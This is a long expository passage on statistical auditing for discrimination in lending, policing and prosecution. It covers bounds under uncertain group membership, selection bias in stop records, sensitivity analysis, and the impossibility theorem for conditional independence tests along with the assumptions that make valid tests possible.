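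That makes 450 Black and 550 white applicants, but the auditor doesn't know which of them the bank approved. At one extreme, Black applicants received all 250 approvals on the first list and 50 on the second, so their approval rate was 67%, against 45% for white applicants. At the other extreme, Black applicants received only 150 approvals in total, so their rate was 33%, against 73% for white applicants. Without further assumptions, the auditor can conclude only that Δ(x) lies between −39 and +21 percentage points. These limits are called bounds, and they would be just as far apart if the auditor had unlimited records.

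More accurate guesses about race narrow the bounds. If the lists were 98% and 2% Black, the bounds would run from −14 to −6 points, and the auditor could reject parity without knowing anyone's race for certain.

An auditor can get a single number by assuming that the bank treated Black and white applicants on the same list alike. In the original example, this gives approval rates of 51% and 58%, a gap of seven points. But the assumption rules out any discrimination between people with similar names and addresses, which is part of what the audit is meant to detect.

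### Records that begin after a biased decision

So far, the records have included everyone who sought a decision. Police records usually leave out people whom officers saw but chose not to stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that if officers discriminate when choosing whom to stop, comparisons among the people they stopped can badly understate discrimination after the stop.

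In an invented example, officers see 1,000 minority and 1,000 white pedestrians, and in each group 100 are fighting and 200 are jaywalking. They stop everyone who is fighting but only the minority jaywalkers. They then use force against 50% of the minority fighters, 40% of the white fighters and 20% of the minority jaywalkers. The records contain 300 minority stops, 90 of them with force, and 100 white stops, 40 of them with force. Officers seem to treat white people more harshly, using force in 40% of white stops and 30% of minority stops, because the white people they stopped were all fighting.

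A column for the suspected offense would let the auditor compare fighters with fighters and find the ten-point penalty. Knox and colleagues reply that an officer's decisions also depend on things like suspicion or a sense of threat, which no form records. They also want to count the harm from the stop itself. None of the 40 uses of force against minority jaywalkers would have happened if the jaywalkers had been white, since officers would have let them pass.

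They applied this approach to New York police records from 2003 to 2013 and estimate that 39% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were due to discrimination, compared with 10% in an analysis that ignores bias in stops. For handcuffing, correcting for that bias raises the estimated number of people affected from about 10,000 to about 56,000. The correction needs an outside estimate of the share of minority stops that would not have happened if the person had been white, which they put at roughly a third. In a 2026 *Corrigendum*, they report that a coding error had set this share to 0.35 for Black civilians instead of the intended 0.32. Fixing the error changes the figures slightly but doesn't change the conclusions.

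The correction also assumes that officers use force at least as often in stops they would make regardless of the person's race as in racially motivated stops. This is plausible if the first kind are stops for fighting and the second are stops for jaywalking. But the assumption could fail if the most violent officers are also the most biased about whom they stop, and the records could then overstate discrimination.

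### The reply, and when it works

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, defend the ordinary comparison for a narrower question. They consider a prosecutor deciding whether to charge people the police have already arrested. The arrests may have been discriminatory, but the prosecutor learns a person's race only after the arrest, so the auditor can take the arrested people as given and ask how the prosecutor treated them.

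Write D(a) for the charging decision that a person would receive if the prosecutor perceived them as belonging to group a. The comparison works under a condition called subset ignorability:

D(a) ⊥ A | X, among the people in the records, for each group a.

In other words, Black and white arrestees with the same X would be equally likely to be charged if the prosecutor perceived them all as white, and also if the prosecutor perceived them all as Black. This condition holds if X contains everything the prosecutor used besides perceived race. It fails if, for example, the prosecutor also read witness statements that are missing from the auditor's file and are more often available for one race. If the condition and overlap both hold, averaging Δ(x) over the arrested people gives the average effect of perceived race on charging.

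Gaebler and colleagues tested this on simulated arrests with discrimination at both stages. When the analyst had the police report that the simulated prosecutor relied on, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% to 96% of the time, no matter how biased the arrests were. When the analyst lacked the report, the intervals contained it between 1% and 30% of the time.

In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated Using Data Contaminated*, a response to an early draft, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) object that subset ignorability cannot plausibly hold for police violence. The same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and an unrecorded suspicion can influence both decisions. If officers also discriminate in their stops, subset ignorability holds only when the resulting biases happen to cancel exactly, much as the penalty and the savings did in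 the second lending example. Knox and his colleagues see no reason to expect the biases to cancel.

Whether the condition is plausible therefore depends largely on who makes the second decision and what information they use. It is fairly plausible when a prosecutor works from a written file, but Gaebler and colleagues say it is hard to defend when a single officer decides whether to use force. Mortgages look more like the prosecutor example, because a loan officer deals with the applicant and a separate department usually decides from the documents.

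A file of mortgage applications can't show whether loan officers discouraged people from applying. Bhutta and colleagues looked for such discouragement by comparing the number of applications with the number of credit checks that lenders ran on people seeking a mortgage. Black borrowers were somewhat more likely than white borrowers to apply after a credit check, and Hispanic borrowers were somewhat less likely. The comparison covers only people who already had a mortgage, so it could miss discouragement of first-time buyers.

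### Charging decisions in one county

Gaebler and colleagues then studied real felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They compared 25,918 cases by race and 34,871 by sex. The records include the alleged offenses, criminal history, time and place, and whether the case involved a weapon, a gang or an elderly victim. They do not reliably separate Hispanic from other white people, so the researchers inferred Hispanic ethnicity from surnames. Few estimated group shares were near 0 or 1, so overlap was good.

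Prosecutors charged 51% of Black arrestees and 50% of white arrestees. In a linear regression that controlled for the recorded covariates, the rate for Black arrestees was 0.8 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. The rate for men was 2.5 points higher than for women, with an interval from 1.4 to 3.7. If nothing important is missing from the records, the race result is evidence of approximate parity on average, because the whole interval lies within two points of zero. But the records omit some of the information prosecutors used, including forensic evidence.

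The result also doesn't show whether the arrests were fair. Among 1,637 drug possession cases, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly the same rate, yet 62% of those charged were Black, far more than the Black share of the county's population.

### How strong would the missing factor have to be?

An auditor who can't measure U can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong it would have to be to overturn the finding. In the first lending example, savings can explain the whole ten-point gap only if their effect on the chance of approval, multiplied by the difference between the groups in the share of people with savings, comes to 0.10. Neither number can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.10. If the auditor has good evidence that the share differs by no more than five points, savings alone can't explain the whole gap.

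*A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) traces the method to Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, who defended the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1959. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Cornfield's group showed that a hidden factor could explain this only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could name such a factor.

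For the charging study, Gaebler and colleagues used a version for linear regression by Cinelli and Hazlett. It describes U by two numbers. R²_D is the share of the remaining variation in charging that U would explain, once the regression has accounted for race and the recorded covariates. R²_A is the share of the remaining variation in race that U would explain, given those covariates. The most that adding U could move the estimated gap is

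(s_D / s_A) × √( R²_D × R²_A / (1 − R²_A) ),

where s_D and s_A are the standard deviations of that remaining variation in charging and in race. The study's published interval implies that s_D / s_A is about 0.8 for the race comparison. A factor that explained just 1% of the remaining variation in both race and charging could therefore move the estimate by 0.8 points, enough to erase it.

Any estimate close to zero is easy to push across zero, so it is more useful to ask what could hide a penalty large enough to matter. By the same formula, hiding a five-point penalty would take a factor that explained around 6% of the remaining variation in both.

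To judge whether such a factor is likely, the researchers compared it with columns in their data. A missing factor as informative as criminal history or the presence of a weapon could not change the sign of either estimate, but one as informative as the alleged offense or the district could reverse the race estimate and nearly reverse the sex estimate. In the most extreme comparison, the missing factor was as informative as every column except the offense, and the race effect could exceed 13 points. The researchers conclude that race and sex had limited effects on charging. That seems reasonable if the missing forensic evidence is no more closely tied to race than criminal history is, but no one can confirm that from the file.

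In their study of police frisks, Jung and colleagues needed a different version to allow for suspicious answers that officers never wrote down. They treat the missing factor as a yes-or-no variable and choose three numbers: how common it is, how much it raises the odds of a frisk, and how much it raises the odds that the person has a weapon. These numbers, together with the recorded frisk and weapon rates, determine a corrected risk for each person with and without the factor. They then recompute the racial disparities at equal risk, and repeat the calculation with other values of the three numbers. They report that the disparities appear robust to substantial amounts of missing information.

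The analyst decides what counts as substantial. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) uses sensitivity analysis to support formal rulings on whether a system complies with a fairness standard. In one test case, the lower confidence limit for the measured harm stayed at about 0.21 or above, well over the permitted 0.05, at every strength of confounding tested. The ruling is secure only if the strength of the real missing factor falls within the tested range, and choosing that range requires knowledge of how the decisions were made. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* warns that the ease of its method can mislead analysts about how robust a result is.

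## Why a test needs assumptions when covariates are continuous

Suppose now that the bank's file records everything the officers used, without errors, and that women and men both apply at every level of income and debt. The file gives income to the cent, though, and hardly anyone earns exactly $41,203.17. At that value of x the auditor sees a single decision about one man or one woman, which isn't enough to determine either of the approval rates that Δ(x) compares.

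An auditor can compare applicants whose incomes are close. This works if the bank treats close incomes alike, but the auditor is assuming that it does and hasn't observed it. A more sophisticated test would still need an assumption of this kind.

### The theorem

Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, considered tests that hold their level for every continuous population in which parity is true. "Continuous" means here that X has a density, so no single value of x has a positive probability. Writing α for the level, such a test satisfies

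P(reject) ≤ α for every continuous population with D ⊥ A | X.

They proved that the same test must also satisfy

P(reject) ≤ α for every continuous population in which parity fails.

At the 5% level, then, an auditor could ignore the file, reject parity at random with probability 5%, and do as well as any valid test. This is true for every violation, even when a bank approves all men and refuses all women at every income.

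The theorem holds at every sample size, so a larger dataset doesn't remove the need for assumptions. It also holds when all the values are known to lie within fixed limits, such as incomes between zero and ten million dollars. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) reports that researchers have extended the result to auditors who keep collecting records and stop when they choose.

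Shah and Peters state the theorem for three continuous variables, but they note that the proof also works when D and A take only a few values, as in the bank's file. The theorem applies as long as X contains at least one continuous covariate.

The theorem also implies that if a test has a 90% chance of detecting a particular disparity, there are populations with no disparity in which its false alarm rate is 90% or arbitrarily close to it. Useful tests exist, but each has such populations, so the auditor needs a reason to think that the bank's applicants are not one of them.

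### A proof by resampling

Kim, Neykov and colleagues found a simple proof of a closely related result (*Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, 2022), and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a short version of it. The proof constructs a population that satisfies parity but produces almost exactly the same files as one that doesn't.

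A hypothetical bank approves 70% of men and 50% of women at every income. Income has unlimited decimal places, so no two people share one. We draw N people at random from this population, say a billion, and record each person's income, sex and the bank's decision. We then treat the list as a population in its own right.

Each income on the list belongs to exactly one person, so anyone who knows the income can look up the decision, and learning the person's sex adds nothing. D is therefore independent of A given X, and the list satisfies parity. A bank could make the same decisions from a table that assigns one to each exact income without using sex, where men's incomes happen to be marked "approve" more often.

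Next, we draw a file of n = 1,000 people from the list with replacement. Because the list satisfies parity, a valid 5% test rejects with probability at most 5%. This holds for every list the first step could have produced, so it also holds on average over those lists.

But drawing a billion people and then 1,000 of those is almost the same as drawing 1,000 people directly from the original population. The only difference is that the two-step file might contain the same person twice. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair has a 1/N chance of picking the same person, so the chance of any repeat is at most

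n(n − 1) / 2N = (1,000 × 999) / 2,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0005.

The test therefore has at most a 0.0505 probability of rejecting in the original population, where the bank favors men by 20 points. A list of a trillion people lowers this limit to 0.0500005. Since the list can be as long as we like, the probability can't exceed 0.05.

An auditor with about 37,000 records would have an even chance of seeing a repeat from the billion-person list, but a long enough list would make a repeat unlikely in a file of that size. With an unlimited file, the same incomes would keep recurring with the same decisions, and the auditor could recognize the lookup table. Parity given X is therefore still identifiable, but no finite file is large enough to detect every possible list.

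The list contains finitely many incomes, so it isn't a continuous population, and an auditor might need a test to be valid only for continuous ones. We can extend the argument to this case by replacing each listed income with an interval, short enough that no two intervals overlap, and drawing the person's income at random from it. Income now has a density and still identifies the person, so parity still holds. A file from this blurred list looks like a file from the original population with a tiny random error in each income. As the intervals shrink, the effect of that error on any test's rejection probability goes to zero, so the conclusion still holds.

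### Hiding sex in a distant decimal place

Shah and Peters use a different construction in their proof. For the bank, it amounts to taking the same unfair population, cutting off each income after twelve decimal places, and writing the applicant's sex in the thirteenth, with 1 for women and 0 for men. This changes no income by more than a trillionth of a dollar.

In the altered population, income reveals sex, so anyone who knows x already knows A. A therefore adds no information about the decision, and parity holds. Yet every applicant has the same sex and decision as before, and practically the same income. A test that rejects parity for the original file will almost certainly reject it for the altered one too, and the second rejection is a false alarm. Random digits from the fourteenth place onward give income a density again.

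Much of the proof deals with tests that might react to changes of a trillionth of a dollar. Shah and Peters use a finite number of simple boxes to approximate the set of files that lead to rejection. They then show that, among a huge number of ways to hide the digits, at least one works against the test.

Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) gave another proof of the theorem in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*. They showed that any continuous population with bounded values can be turned into one with parity by changing people's recorded values by an arbitrarily small amount.

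The two kinds of population can be far apart by another measure. Shah and Peters show that for some unfair populations, every population with parity differs from them by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. An auditor who knew that the information was in the thirteenth decimal place could read that digit and recognize the altered population at once. But the event varies with the populations being compared. The information could be in any decimal place, and no single test on a finite file can check them all.

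### Where valid tests exist

The difficulty is specific to conditioning on something continuous. To test demographic parity, which holds nothing fixed, an auditor can shuffle the sex column at random many times and recompute the gap in approval rates after each shuffle. If sex and decision are independent, the real file is statistically like the shuffled ones, so its gap should rarely be among the largest. This permutation test holds its level exactly at any sample size, and it assumes only that the records are independent draws from one population.

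The method also works when X takes a limited number of values. At Berkeley, an auditor could shuffle applicants' sexes within each department. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that when X is discrete, some test holds its level at every sample size and has power approaching 100% against every violation as the sample grows.

These tests depend on applicants who match exactly. Suppose ten strata each contain one man and one woman, and in all ten the bank approved the man and refused the woman. Under parity, the bank was equally likely to have approved the woman and refused the man in each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely arrangements. The observed arrangement is the worst for women, so the p-value is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. If the same twenty people all have different incomes, no two of them can be swapped. The only permitted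 shuffle leaves the data unchanged, so the p-value is 1 whatever the bank did.

Why not round the incomes? An auditor can sort applicants into bands and shuffle within each band, but that tests parity given the band, which is a different hypothesis. Take an even-handed bank and a band from $30,000 to $40,000. In the lower half of the band the bank approves 40% of applicants, and in the upper half 80%, whatever their sex. If 70% of the women in the band are in the lower half and 70% of the men are in the upper half, the approval rates for the whole band are

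women: 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%

men: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 80% = 68%.

The auditor finds a 16-point gap that the bank's rule did not create, and a larger file makes this false alarm more likely. Narrower bands reduce the problem if approval rates and the proportions of men and women change slowly with income. Local permutation tests rely on this assumption.

In 2012, Györfi and Walk published a test that they believed could detect every violation of conditional independence without any such assumption. Neykov and colleagues found a likely gap in the proof. The proof seems to overlook this effect of averaging, because it treats variables that are independent at each value of the covariate as if they were also independent within each band.

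### Covariates that rarely repeat

The problem remains even though all data stored on a computer, including income to the cent, is discrete. Kim and colleagues show that the difficulty depends on how often values of X repeat, whether X is continuous or discrete. If X is equally likely to take any of K values, and K grows much faster than n⁴, every valid test becomes powerless as n grows.

Angelopoulos and colleagues set a sharper version as an exercise. If a test is valid for every discrete population with parity, then

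power ≤ α + P(at least two people in the file have the same x).

The argument is similar to the one for the lookup table. Suppose we pick one person at random from each stratum x and give everyone in that stratum this person's sex and decision. The new population satisfies parity because x determines both sex and decision. Averaged over the random picks, a file in which no two people share an x has the same probability as in the original population. Only a file in which at least two people share an x can help the auditor distinguish the two populations.

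Covariates that each look coarse can together behave almost like a continuous one. Suppose the bank's X consists of income in 200 bands, debt in 100 bands, a credit score with 551 possible values, and 40 possible lengths of employment. That makes about 441 million combinations. If all of them were equally likely, the chance that at least two of 1,000 applicants match would be about 0.1%, so a valid 5% test would have at most 5.1% power.

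With 100,000 applicants the auditor should expect about 11 matching pairs, so the limit above no longer rules out a useful test. But if the sexes and the decisions are evenly split, only about six of those pairs contain a man and a woman, and the man and woman received different decisions in only about three. Three such pairs allow eight arrangements, so even if the bank favored the man in all three, shuffling within strata would give a p-value no lower than 1/8.

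Real applicants aren't spread evenly over the combinations, so there are more matches than there would otherwise be. Many people have no debt and a typical income, and they match more often. But most of the evidence then comes from applicants with common profiles, and an audit can conclude little from it about anyone else.

### Tests whose level holds only in the limit

So far, the test has had to hold its level at every sample size. Many standard tests offer less than this. Their false alarm rate approaches α only as the file grows, and this weaker guarantee comes in two versions:

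uniform level: lim supₙ supₚ P(reject) ≤ α

pointwise level: supₚ lim supₙ P(reject) ≤ α.

Here supₚ takes the worst case over populations with parity, and lim supₙ is the highest value that the rejection rate keeps returning to as n grows. If a test has uniform level, then for any margin the auditor chooses, there is one sample size large enough to keep the rejection rate no more than that margin above the nominal level for every population with parity. If the test has only pointwise level, the sample size needed depends on the population and may have no upper limit, so an auditor's file of any size can be far too small for some population with parity.

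Shah and Peters's theorem also covers uniform level, but not pointwise level. Sutherland points out that even the t-test, the textbook method for testing whether an average is zero, has only pointwise level when the data can follow any distribution with finite variance. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no uniform-level test of that hypothesis has any power.

A quantity that equals −999,999 once in a million times and 1 otherwise has an average of exactly zero. But a sample of 1,000 will almost always consist entirely of ones, and any sensible analyst would conclude that the average is positive. People still use the t-test because they rarely expect data like that, and because with enough data the test detects every nonzero average.

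*Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) shows that no test of conditional parity can work like the t-test when measurements have finite precision and the population can be of any kind. It leaves open whether assuming a density would help. Györfi and Walk's result would have implied that such a test exists, as would a 2011 proof sketch for the kernel conditional independence test (KCI), which uses similarity functions called kernels to look for remaining dependence between D and A. Sutherland found an error in the sketch, and one of its authors acknowledged a gap.

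Sutherland has now shown that no test with pointwise level α can reliably detect every violation of parity, however large the file gets. For any such test and any margin above α, there is a violation against which the test's power eventually stays within that margin. For example, a test at the 5% level has long-run power below 5.1% against some violation.

The "(Quite)" in Sutherland's title refers to a positive result. Some tests with pointwise level have long-run power above α against every violation. One of them starts with a measure of the total violation, which for the bank could be

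V = the average over applicants of e(x)(1 − e(x)) |Δ(x)|.

V is zero exactly when there is no gap at any income where both sexes apply, apart from incomes so rare that their total probability is zero. The test estimates V from the file and then rejects at random, with a probability that rises with the estimate. For a cut-off c that the auditor chooses, the long-run rejection rate is

α + (1 − α) × min(1, V/c).

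Suppose half the applicants at every income are women, and the auditor sets α = 0.05 and c = 0.025. A ten-point gap at every income gives V = 0.025, so with enough data the test will almost certainly detect it. A two-point gap gives V = 0.005 and a long-run power of 24%. If parity holds, the test rejects it 5% of the time.

The auditor might try to catch smaller violations by letting c shrink toward zero as the file grows. If c shrinks slowly enough, the power approaches 100% for every violation. But Sutherland proves that, for any test with this property, the false alarm rate in some population with parity keeps returning to nearly 100% as the file grows.

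| Guarantee about false alarms | Power when X is continuous |
|---|---|
| At most α at every sample size, for every population with parity | At most α against every violation |
| Uniform level α | In the long run, at most α against every violation |
| Pointwise level α | In the long run, can exceed α against every violation, but can't approach 100% against all of them |

The proof uses a population divided into very narrow income bands. In odd-numbered bands, 25% of applicants are women and the bank approves 75% of everyone. In even-numbered bands, 75% are women and the bank approves 25% of everyone. Parity holds at every income because the bank treats the sexes alike within each band. But over any income range that covers many bands, the bank approves 37.5% of women and 62.5% of men. As the bands get narrower, a given test's chance of rejecting parity for this bank approaches its chance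 of rejecting parity for a bank with that 25-point gap at every income.

Sutherland then combines infinitely many striped regions. Suppose a test with pointwise level could eventually detect every violation. The construction starts with a real disparity in one region of incomes and a file large enough for the test to reject almost every time. It then replaces the disparity with stripes so narrow that the rejection rate at that sample size barely changes. The same steps are repeated in another region, with so few applicants that a file of the earlier size would almost never include one of them, and the test again rejects almost every time at some larger sample size. Continuing forever gives a single population in which parity holds everywhere but the test keeps raising false alarms at larger and larger sample sizes, which contradicts pointwise level.

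### Are these populations too contrived to matter?

No bank bases its lending decisions on the thirteenth decimal place of income, or switches between lenient and strict rules with every fraction of a cent. An auditor may reasonably consider a test good enough for practical use if it fails only in such cases.

This is right about those particular populations. The theorems concern the worst case, and they don't imply that a given test will raise too many false alarms on ordinary loan files. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) examines how kernel tests behave with more ordinary data.

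But dismissing these populations requires an assumption about how the bank's decisions and its applicants vary with X. The assumption may be a good one, but the auditor needs to state it because the conclusion depends on it. If a test rejects parity, the bank can reply that its rule depends on fine differences in X that the auditor's method treated as unimportant. In general, the auditor can't refute this from the records alone, and needs some other reason to believe that the rule doesn't depend on such differences, such as the bank's written lending policy.

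Milder versions of the problem are common. The 16-point false gap in the income band arose because approval rates and the mix of sexes both changed within the band, and the stripes are an extreme form of this. If a bank uses a cut-off credit score, its approval rates jump at the cut-off. With hundreds of covariates, it is much harder to say which applicants are similar, and the covariates together may nearly identify a person's sex.

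The theorems hold even when overlap is good. On the billion-person list, and in the population with the hidden digit, each income belongs to only one sex, so a careful auditor would have nothing to compare. But every band of the striped population contains both sexes in substantial numbers, and a test that is valid for all such populations still can't detect the corresponding 25-point gap.

Researchers respond to the theorem by requiring a test to be valid for fewer populations. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence: an adaptive binning perspective*, list the main ways to do this. The auditor can assume a particular statistical model, use a known or accurately estimated distribution of group membership given X, restrict the shape of the relationships, or assume that they change smoothly with X.

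Assuming only that the approval rate and the share of women change smoothly with income is too weak. Sutherland also proves the pointwise result with smooth waves in place of stripes, so that neither rate ever jumps as income changes. These populations share no common limit on how quickly the rates can rise and fall, so the proof can always use waves that are too fine for the test at hand. The auditor therefore has to assume a specific limit, for example that both rates change by at most two percentage points between incomes $1,000 apart.

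## Choosing an assumption that makes the test possible

An auditor can get around the impossibility theorem by assuming a limit on how quickly approval rates and group shares change with income, but another assumption may be easier to defend. For example, the bank's lending policy might make it clear that a higher credit score never hurts an applicant, or the auditor might have good figures on the share of women among applicants at each income. Each assumption allows a different test, with different ways of failing.

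### Exact strata

If enough applicants match exactly, the auditor can shuffle the sex labels within each stratum, as in the Berkeley example, and count how often a shuffled file looks at least as bad for women as the real one. Take a file of 18 applicants in four strata:

| Stratum | Women approved | Men approved | Ways to assign the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 20 |
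| 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 10 |
| 4 | no women applied | 2 of 3 | 1 |

There are 6 × 20 × 10 × 1 = 1,200 ways to assign the labels, all equally likely if parity holds. The bank approved one woman, and at most one woman is approved in 48 of the 1,200 arrangements, so the p-value is 48/1,200 = 0.04. Stratum 4 doesn't affect the p-value because it contains only men. A stratum where everyone got the same decision wouldn't affect it either.

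A real file has too many arrangements to list, so the auditor can draw 999 of them at random. To get the p-value, the auditor counts the draws at least as extreme as the observed file, adds one, and divides by 1,000. Adding one counts the observed file among the arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this test holds its level whatever measure of disparity the auditor chooses. It works best when the bank itself uses categories. For example, if the bank's scorecard distinguishes only ten income bands, the auditor can use the same bands and the matches are exact.

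When the test fails, it misses disparities. The warning sign is a file where most strata contain only one person, one sex or one decision. Kim and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which the two variables under test were identical for everybody, and the test's power still fell quickly as the number of possible covariate values rose from 10 to 120.

### Bins of similar applicants

When exact matches are scarce, the auditor can shuffle labels within bins of similar applicants, but this can create a false gap like the one in the $30,000 to $40,000 income band. Suppose a bank's approval rate rises by two percentage points for each point of credit score, from 0% at 600 to 100% at 650, whatever the applicant's sex. Men in this range average 630 and women 620, so the bank approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. An auditor who puts the whole range into one bin finds a 20-percentage-point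 gap, although the bank's rule uses only the score.

Narrower bins shrink this false gap quickly. In the table below, the scores have many decimal places and are evenly spread, and the share of women falls steadily from 80% at a score of 600 to 20% at 650. These conditions produce the averages above. The last two columns show how often a 5% test of the average gap would wrongly reject parity.

| Bin width, in points of score | False gap, in percentage points | False alarms, 2,000 applicants | False alarms, 50,000 applicants |
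|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 25 | 5.5 | 77% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 7% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 5% | 5% |

Halving the bin width cuts the false gap to about a quarter, because the approval rate and the share of women each vary half as much within a bin. A real gap of the same size at every score would barely change. An auditor should repeat the test with narrower bins and be suspicious of a gap that keeps shrinking. Ten-point bins are nearly good enough for 2,000 applicants but not for 50,000.

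Narrower bins contain fewer comparable people. With one covariate this hardly matters at first, because one-point bins still hold about 40 of the 2,000 applicants each. With ten covariates, even cutting each one in half creates 1,024 bins, with about two applicants per bin, and those two may not be very similar.

Kim and colleagues worked out how narrow the bins have to be. Let L be the most that approval rates or group shares can change per unit of X, and h the width of the widest bin. The false alarm rate is then at most

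α + C√n × Lh,

where C is a constant. They also proved that the requirement can't be relaxed in general. If the bins narrow too slowly as the file grows, some tests of this kind will raise false alarms almost every time in some populations that satisfy both parity and the smoothness assumption.

Chen and colleagues improved the bound in July 2026 to

α + 4nL²h².

Halving the bin width cuts the allowance for extra false alarms to a quarter under the newer bound, compared with half under the older one. The newer result also lets the auditor look at the covariates before choosing the bins, as long as the choice doesn't depend on anyone's sex or decision. The auditor can therefore sort applicants by score and put equal numbers in each bin, even as few as two, whereas fixed bins can put most applicants in a few bins and very few in the others.

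For pairs, the extra false alarm rate is at most four times the sum, over all pairs, of

(difference in approval rate) × (difference in group share).

In the example with 2,000 applicants, this adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the 5% level. The formula multiplies the two differences, so one can be large if the other is small. Suppose the bank instead refuses everyone below 625 and approves everyone above it. At most one pair straddles the cut-off, and its two members are almost equally likely to be women, so the jump adds little to the level.

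Tiny bins also lose less power than one might expect. In a linear model that Chen and colleagues analyze, a test using pairs needs about twice as many records as the best possible test, which uses the true distributions. Bins of six need only about 20% more. In their simulations, bins of six came close to the best test's power, while the largest bins pushed the false alarm rate close to 100% in small files. An auditor with one or two continuous covariates should probably start with small bins and widen them only for a good reason.

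One such reason is that the measure of disparity needs many people per bin. Kim and colleagues propose shuffling within narrow bins but computing the measure over wide ones. In the credit score example, shuffling within one-point bins leaves women with lower scores on average, so the shuffled files also have a gap of about 20 points over the whole range, and the real file no longer stands out. In a simulation with 100 records, this method gave fewer false alarms than ordinary binning as the rates became wavier, with only slightly less power.

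### Approval that never falls as the score rises

An auditor may know very little about how fast approval rates change with credit score but still be confident about the direction. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (Hore, Soloff and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such cases, with loan approval as one of its motivating examples. The test assumes only that people with higher scores are at least as likely to be approved, so the approval rate can jump at a cut-off or stay flat for a hundred points.

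To look for bias against women, the auditor pairs each man with a woman whose score is the same or slightly higher, without looking at the decisions. If parity holds and approval never falls with the score, the woman in each pair has at least as good a chance of approval as the man. Suppose there are 40 pairs, and the bank makes the same decision for both people in 24 of them. In the other 16, it approves only the man 12 times and only the woman 4 times. The auditor compares this with the results of randomly swapping the decisions within pairs, which here is like tossing 16 fair coins. The probability of at least 12 heads is 0.038, so a test at the 5% level rejects parity.

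The test's level holds exactly at any sample size, however far apart the paired scores are. In the earlier example, where women averaged 620 and men 630, wide bins produced a false gap because they compared women with higher-scoring men, which this test never does.

However, distance between the scores reduces the test's power, because a woman's higher score can offset a penalty against her. In simulations with 1,000 records, Hore and colleagues found that the false alarm rate usually dropped further below the chosen level as the trend got steeper, a sign that the test was becoming stricter than necessary.

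The auditor can keep the scores close by pairing only neighbors in the sorted file. But if half the applicants are women, only about one neighboring pair in four consists of a man and a slightly higher-scoring woman. Hore and colleagues also suggest sorting applicants into bins by score and matching people across adjacent bins, which uses more of the file but allows larger score differences within pairs. Binning works well if the trend is gentle or the file is large.

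With several covariates, the woman has to do at least as well as the man on every one. With ten unrelated covariates, a randomly chosen woman meets this condition for a given man about once in 1,024 tries. The test also detects bias in only one direction. An auditor worried about both directions can run it twice, at half the significance level each time.

Hore and colleagues also tried the test on medical records from 768 people in the Pima community near Phoenix, Arizona. The risk of diabetes rises with age, so they held age fixed and asked which of six other measurements were still related to the disease. Across repeated random halves of the data, the average p-value for the number of pregnancies rose from 0.001 to above 0.4 after controlling for age. Blood glucose and body mass index remained significant.

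The assumption would be wrong for a subsidized loan with an income ceiling. A man just below the ceiling might get the loan while a woman just above it doesn't, and enough pairs like this would lead the test to reject parity even if the lender ignored sex. Approval rates that fall over part of the range are a sign of this problem. For an ordinary credit score, the assumption is one of the easier ones to defend, because the lender would have trouble arguing that it prefers worse scores.

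### A known group share

The conditional randomization test makes no assumption about how the bank decides. It requires the auditor to know e(x), the share of women among applicants with covariates x. Kim and colleagues credit Candès and colleagues with formalizing the approach in 2018. The steps are:

1. Choose a measure of disparity, such as the difference in approval rates, and compute it on the real file.
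2. Give every applicant a new sex label at random, making each one a woman with probability e(x) and leaving the covariates and decisions alone.
3. Compute the same measure on the relabeled file.
4. Repeat the relabeling 999 times, and compute the p-value as in the shuffling test.

If parity holds, the decision adds no information about sex once X is known. The real labels are then another draw from the probabilities used for relabeling, so the real file should look like the relabeled ones. In the credit score example, the relabeled files have an average gap of about 20 points in approval rates, because women are still more common at low scores under the new labels. The real gap is also 20 points, so the test correctly gives no evidence against parity.

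This depends on an accurate e(x). An auditor who assumed that half of applicants were women at every score would produce relabeled files with an average gap of zero, and the real file would look like clear evidence of bias. Much smaller errors matter too. Suppose the auditor estimates that the share of women falls from 75% to 25%, when it actually falls from 80% to 20%. The estimate is off by at most five points, but the average gap in the relabeled files is about 17 points instead of 20. A 5% test would raise a false alarm about a third of the time with 2,000 applicants and almost every time with 50,000.

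A measure that also adjusts the decisions for the score, as the generalised covariance measure (GCM) does, would be less sensitive to these errors. But Kim and colleagues caution that the method may be unsuitable where the distribution is hard to estimate.

The test is most attractive when the auditor has many more records of who applies than of what the bank decided. The extra records can improve the estimate of e(x) even though they contain no decisions. General census figures are riskier, because the share of women among loan applicants at a given income may differ from their share among all people with that income.

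To check the estimate, the auditor can compare the predicted and actual numbers of women within narrow ranges of the covariates, using records not used in the estimate. Checking only the total isn't enough, because assuming 50% at every score gives exactly the right total but is 30 percentage points too low at a score of 600. The auditor should also look for poor overlap, since relabeling changes very little where nearly all applicants belong to one sex.

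### A regression model

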